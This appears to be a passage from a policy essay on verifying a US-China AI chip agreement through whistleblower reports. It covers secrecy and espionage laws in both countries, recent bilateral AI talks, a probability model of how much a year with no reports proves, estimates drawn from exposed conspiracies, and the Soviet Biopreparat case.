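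### China's rules on secrets and rewards

China already pays people to report wrongdoing, including by their employers. In 2019 its cabinet, the State Council, called for generous rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major risks. Under national work-safety rules issued in 2018, people who report major hazards or illegal operations can receive 15 per cent of the resulting fine, with a minimum of 3,000 yuan and a maximum of 300,000 yuan (about $42,000). The government could extend such a scheme to undeclared chips, and it might find many that private companies had hidden.

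Different rules apply to state secrets. China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers defence, science and technology, among other areas. Staff with access to secrets need approval to go abroad, and restrictions on their travel and employment continue for a time after they leave their posts. These controls would stop whistleblowers from leaving the country, as the asylum proposals require them to do.

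China's criminal law is even harsher. Anyone who unlawfully gives state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation or individual normally faces five to ten years in prison. Especially serious cases can bring a life sentence, or the death penalty if the harm to the state is particularly grave. Under a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, "intelligence" includes unpublished matters that concern national security, and a document without a secrecy mark can still count as secret if the person should have known its importance. A count of undeclared chips at a military site would almost certainly qualify as intelligence or a state secret.

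Even a report about a private company carries risks. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids people in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A technician in Shanghai who sent BIS a delivery list could break this law even if the list contained no state secret.

China's reward rules could also work against a treaty's informants. Since 2022, the Ministry of State Security has paid citizens under national rules for reporting threats to national security, including spying. Rewards start below 10,000 yuan and can exceed 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for the most important tips. If an engineer told foreign inspectors about hidden chips, a colleague who noticed could earn a reward by reporting the engineer.

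A treaty would therefore need a change in Chinese law. China could give standing approval for reports to the treaty's technical body that cover only the location and number of AI chips, and instruct the security ministry not to treat them as espionage. Exchanging declarations would make this easier, since the other side would already know the official number of chips. But informants would have to rely on the leadership's continuing interest in the treaty, because the Communist Party controls China's courts. In 2017 the country's chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

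The United States would have to change its law too. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for giving defence information to someone not entitled to it, and up to life in prison, or in some cases death, for passing it to a foreign government to that government's advantage. An American contractor who told an international body about an undeclared military cluster could not argue in defence that the disclosure served the public interest. American courts are more independent than China's, but they would still have to apply the Act.

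### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Talks between the two governments have not come close to any of this. They held their first official meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Officials would use the channel to contact each other, so an engineer or a customs broker could not use it to report anything.

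Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The published accounts mention no chip declarations, inspections, protection for informants or reward fund.

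The new channel resembles the secure communication between senior officials that Scher and colleagues propose as an early step in a gradual route to their agreement. At that stage, the two governments would also exchange confidential yearly disclosures, including the locations and capacities of their data centres.

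## How much the absence of reports proves

If the United States and China exchanged yearly lists of their data centres, each would have to decide what to conclude when nobody reported a site missing from the other's list. A national chip authority faces the same problem with every chip owner. A year without a tip may mean there is nothing to report, or that the people who know have kept quiet.

### The chance that somebody speaks

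Suppose *n* people know about a hidden stockpile, and each has the same chance *p* of reporting it within a year, whatever the others do. The chance that they all stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance *D* of at least one report is

*D* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of a report is 18 per cent with 20 people and 95 per cent with 300. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, those chances fall to 2 and 26 per cent.

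How much the absence of reports proves also depends on how suspicious the authority was beforehand. Suppose 100 owners have similar gaps in their purchase records, and 20 of them have a hidden stockpile. If 300 people know about each stockpile and *p* is 1 per cent, about 19 of the 20 guilty owners will be reported within a year. That leaves one guilty owner among the 81 whom nobody has reported, so the chance that a given one of them is hiding chips falls from 20 per cent to 1.2 per cent. If only 20 people know about each stockpile, about 16 guilty owners remain among 96 unreported owners, and the chance is still 17 per cent.

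In general, an authority that starts with a belief *b* should hold this belief after a silent year:

*b*(1 − *D*) / [*b*(1 − *D*) + 1 − *b*].

| People who know | Chance that each reports in a year | Chance of at least one report | Belief after a silent year, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 17% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 19.7% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 26% | 16% |

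Longer silence is stronger evidence. With 20 people and a *p* of 1 per cent, five silent years lower the belief to 8 per cent and ten years lower it to 3 per cent. With a *p* of 0.1 per cent, ten silent years lower it only to 17 per cent.

Baker and colleagues stress the number and loyalty of accomplices. In this model, the number is *n*, and loyalty lowers *p*. An authority can estimate *n* from the size of a site but has much less information for estimating *p*. A tenfold error in *p* is the difference between the absence of reports giving near certainty and giving hardly any evidence.

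### When everyone has the same reason to keep quiet

The formula treats each witness's decision to report as independent, but people who work together share an employer, a government and often an opinion of the rules. If one stays silent out of patriotism or fear of prison, the others may well do the same.

Suppose there is an even chance that nobody in the workforce would ever speak. The chance of a report then cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many people know. With 300 people and a *p* of 1 per cent in the workforces that might talk, that chance drops from 95 to 48 per cent. A year without reports lowers the authority's belief from 20 to 12 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent, and neither further silence nor another thousand employees could bring it below 11 per cent.

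Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect. Suppose the authority thinks that *p* is equally likely to be 1, 0.1 or 0.01 per cent, and that 300 people would know about a stockpile. It should calculate the chance of a report for each value and then average the results, which gives 41 per cent. Using the average *p*, 0.37 per cent, would give 67 per cent, which is too high. The authority's belief that there is a hidden stockpile is then 13 per cent after one silent year, 11 per cent after two, and still 8 per cent after five. It falls slowly because each silent year is evidence that the staff are unlikely to report, as well as evidence that the owner is honest.

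Many of the staff may not know that the chips are undeclared. If only one in ten of the 300 realises it, *n* is 30 and the chance of a report falls from 95 to 26 per cent. A reward that requires only an address and a rough count could prompt some of the other 270 to report, but people who suspect nothing have little reason to do so.

The authority may also receive a true report and fail to act on it. If staff test each tip with two independent checks that each pass 80 per cent of true tips, the chance that a single tip leads to action falls by about a third, and the 95 per cent becomes 85. That loss is tolerable, but it is much worse if the whole office has stalled, as former officials say happened with chip inquiries at the Commerce Department, because then no report leads to action. Before treating a quiet year as evidence, the authority should check whether any of the tips it rejected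 name the same owner or address.

### Estimates from secrets that came out

The best-known attempt to measure *p* comes from a physicist who wanted to know whether thousands of people could have kept quiet about a faked moon landing. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three secrets that insiders had exposed:

- **PRISM:** the National Security Agency (NSA) programme for spying on internet users that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.
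- **The Tuskegee study:** US health officials left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis in order to observe the disease, until Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972.
- **The FBI laboratory:** Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, revealed that its forensic tests were unsound.

For each case, Grimes took the number of people who might have known and the number of years before exposure. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by then, and calculated the lowest *p* that would make it that high.

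| Case | People counted | Years | Lowest *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

A year without reports is weak evidence against a hidden chip stockpile known to 300 people, even by the estimates in Grimes's paper. The paper concluded that large conspiracies soon fail, and news outlets took it as proof that people cannot keep secrets. But at its highest estimate of each person's yearly chance of exposing a secret, 300 people have only a 7 per cent chance of producing a report in a year. Silence would then lower a 20 per cent belief that the stockpile exists to 19 per cent. At the lowest estimate, the chance of a report is about 0.1 per cent. An authority would need some 12,000 witnesses to have a 95 per cent chance of a report within a year, even at the highest estimate.

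His formula differs slightly from the one above. He treats the yearly chance of at least one leak as a rate, so no secret can have more than a 63 per cent chance of coming out in its first year, even if millions of people know it. This hardly matters when *p* and *n* are small, but it would lower the 95 per cent chance for 300 people to 61 per cent.

#### What the estimates get wrong

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022), a philosopher's defence of judging each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, raises several objections, some implying that Grimes's figures are too high and others that they are too low.

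Grimes sampled only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that stayed hidden, but including them would lower *p*. Grimes concedes that this may bias his estimates upwards, but thinks his generous counts of the people involved more than offset the bias.

The second problem is the head counts. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. Grimes deliberately used high counts to get a lower bound on *p*, but the effect is large. He mentions that 28 FBI agents did the discredited hair analysis, and if only they knew, *p* in that case rises from 0.02 to 0.4 per cent. The PRISM case would give 1 per cent only if about 12 people had known.

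The length of the Tuskegee study is also disputed. Grimes counted from 1947, when withholding penicillin made the study unethical in his view. Hagen objects that officials had deceived the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers *p* in that case by more than a third.

Hagen's most useful point for a chip authority is that people had spoken up earlier in these cases without ending the secrecy. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and members of Congress paid attention, but little changed. A group that included a Public Health Service employee wrote to two newspapers about the Tuskegee study, without result. Whitehurst sent his superiors hundreds of letters. Grimes therefore measured how often a secret becomes public knowledge, which happens less often than someone reporting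 it. Snowden succeeded partly because he had documents. An office that takes reports seriously and can send inspectors should need less proof than a newspaper does, so its *p* should be higher than Grimes's.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies an expanded model to rumours about the pandemic, but it takes *p* from the lowest figure in the earlier work, so it does not add an independent estimate.

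The 2010 survey of American federal employees found a much higher reporting rate, nearly half, at which five witnesses would give a 96 per cent chance of a report. But much of what the employees saw may have been minor, and telling a supervisor counted as reporting. Estimates of *p* therefore range from less than a thousandth of 1 per cent to almost 50 per cent, depending on how serious the secret is and whom people have to tell. For a company in a country with a trusted reporting office, 0.1 to 1 per cent seems reasonable, but this is only a guess.

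### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then built the world's largest programme to make them. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, put its staff at about 40,000, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The whole programme employed about 70,000 people.

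Western governments had some suspicions, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, but they greatly underestimated the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. The National Security Archive dates his defection to late October 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began. Alibek defected in 1992.

If all 40,000 employees had known the secret, Grimes's method would put *p* at about one in 850,000 a year. Most of them did not officially know. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes extreme compartmentalisation, with a special clearance for the few who needed access. At Vector, a large institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance, while others heard that the work was civilian or defensive. If the share was the same throughout Biopreparat,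 about 290 people knew, and *p* was about 0.02 per cent a year. Many more must have guessed, which would make *p* lower.

The case rules out a *p* of 1 per cent for a programme like this. If 290 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of speaking every year, the odds against 15 years of silence would be more than a billion billion to one. Even at 0.1 per cent, the chance of 15 years of silence would be only about 1 per cent.

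Soviet weapons scientists stayed quiet partly because the state gave them all the same reason to. The former scientists whom Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed had all been required to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons too. Some found this claim crude, but others may have believed it.

Biopreparat's employees also had nobody safe to tell. They could not travel freely, no treaty body was taking reports, and no country had promised to protect their families. A chip agreement that provided these freedoms and protections should make reports more likely, though nobody can say by how much. Without such provisions, the absence of reports from a closed state's military sites is almost no evidence against a hidden stockpile. At a *p* of 0.02 per cent, a year without reports from 300 people lowers a 20 per cent belief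 that a stockpile exists to about 19 per cent.

Some governments knew what Pasechnik had reported years before the public did. Britain shared his account with the United States, and the two governments raised the matter privately with Moscow in 1990. Soviet leaders denied everything. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, but newspaper readers did not learn Pasechnik's name and story until 1994, according to Zilinskas. A country that had not been told would have counted 1990 as a year without a report. Members of a chip agreement should therefore find out whether anyone has reported to another member before they draw conclusions from receiving no reports themselves.

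### Running clusters and stored chips

The figures of 300 and 20 people roughly match two kinds of stockpile. A hidden cluster training a model like GPT-4, which had 287 named contributors, could easily involve 300 people, while a warehouse of crated chips might involve 20.

Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that staff can maintain all the hardware together at a single large site, so computing spread over many sites should need more people and create more potential witnesses.

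A running cluster also gains witnesses as staff turn over, because people who leave still know what they saw. Suppose 300 people know at the start and 60 newcomers replace leavers each year. By the fifth year, 540 people have known. With a *p* of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report over the five years is 88 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if nobody had left.

Grimes's original calculation was wrong for groups that change in size. For secrets that need no upkeep, his curves showed the chance that the secret had come out rising and then falling as the people who knew it died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. A reader, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out the underlying error three days after publication. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed it by adding up the risk over time, so the total can level off but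 never fall. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

For stored chips, the cumulative chance of a report may level off early. A driver is most likely to report a strange delivery soon after making it, and may have forgotten the address two years later. If 20 people each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting in the first year, and that chance halves every year afterwards, the chance that anyone ever reports is only 33 per cent. An authority that initially put the chance of a hidden stockpile at 20 per cent would then lower its estimate to 14 per cent if no report ever came. Ten years without a report should therefore reassure an authority very little about a warehouse, though somewhat more about a working data centre.

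The difference may shrink as AI takes over more of the work at active clusters. If AI reduced the number of people from 300 to 60, the chance of a report within a year, with *p* at 1 per cent, would drop from 95 to 45 per cent.

### Making silence more informative

Raising existing rewards may not change these numbers much. The number of qui tam suits rose by 6.9 per cent after courts increased the reward. If *p* rose from 0.1 per cent by the same proportion, the chance that at least one of 300 people reports would go from 26 to 27 per cent.

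Interviewing potential witnesses could provide stronger evidence than waiting for them to report. Scher and Thiergart expect both interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Suppose each of 20 witnesses has a 1 per cent chance of volunteering a report but a 10 per cent chance of revealing the stockpile in a private interview, on purpose or by accident. Interviewing all 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of revealing it, and if none of them did, a 20 per cent estimate that the stockpile exists would fall to 3 per cent. The 10 per cent is hypothetical, and the authority has to find the right 20 people, which is hard when most of them work for hauliers and dealers.

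An authority could also measure the chance of a report by running a milder version of Szilard's game of hidden bombs. It could arrange with a few senior managers at different companies to leave 20 batches of chips off the companies' declarations, then wait a year. If employees reported 12 of them, the best estimate of *D* would be 60 per cent. The absence of reports about a similar owner would then lower a 20 per cent belief that it was hiding chips to 9 per cent. Because 20 trials leave a wide margin of error, the lowered figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 14 per cent.

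Even this test would probably overstate how much an absence of reports proves. Companies that volunteer are likely to treat informants well, and their staff have less to fear than people whose employer has something to hide. The authority should therefore treat the result as an upper limit and repeat the test in industries and countries where people have more to fear.
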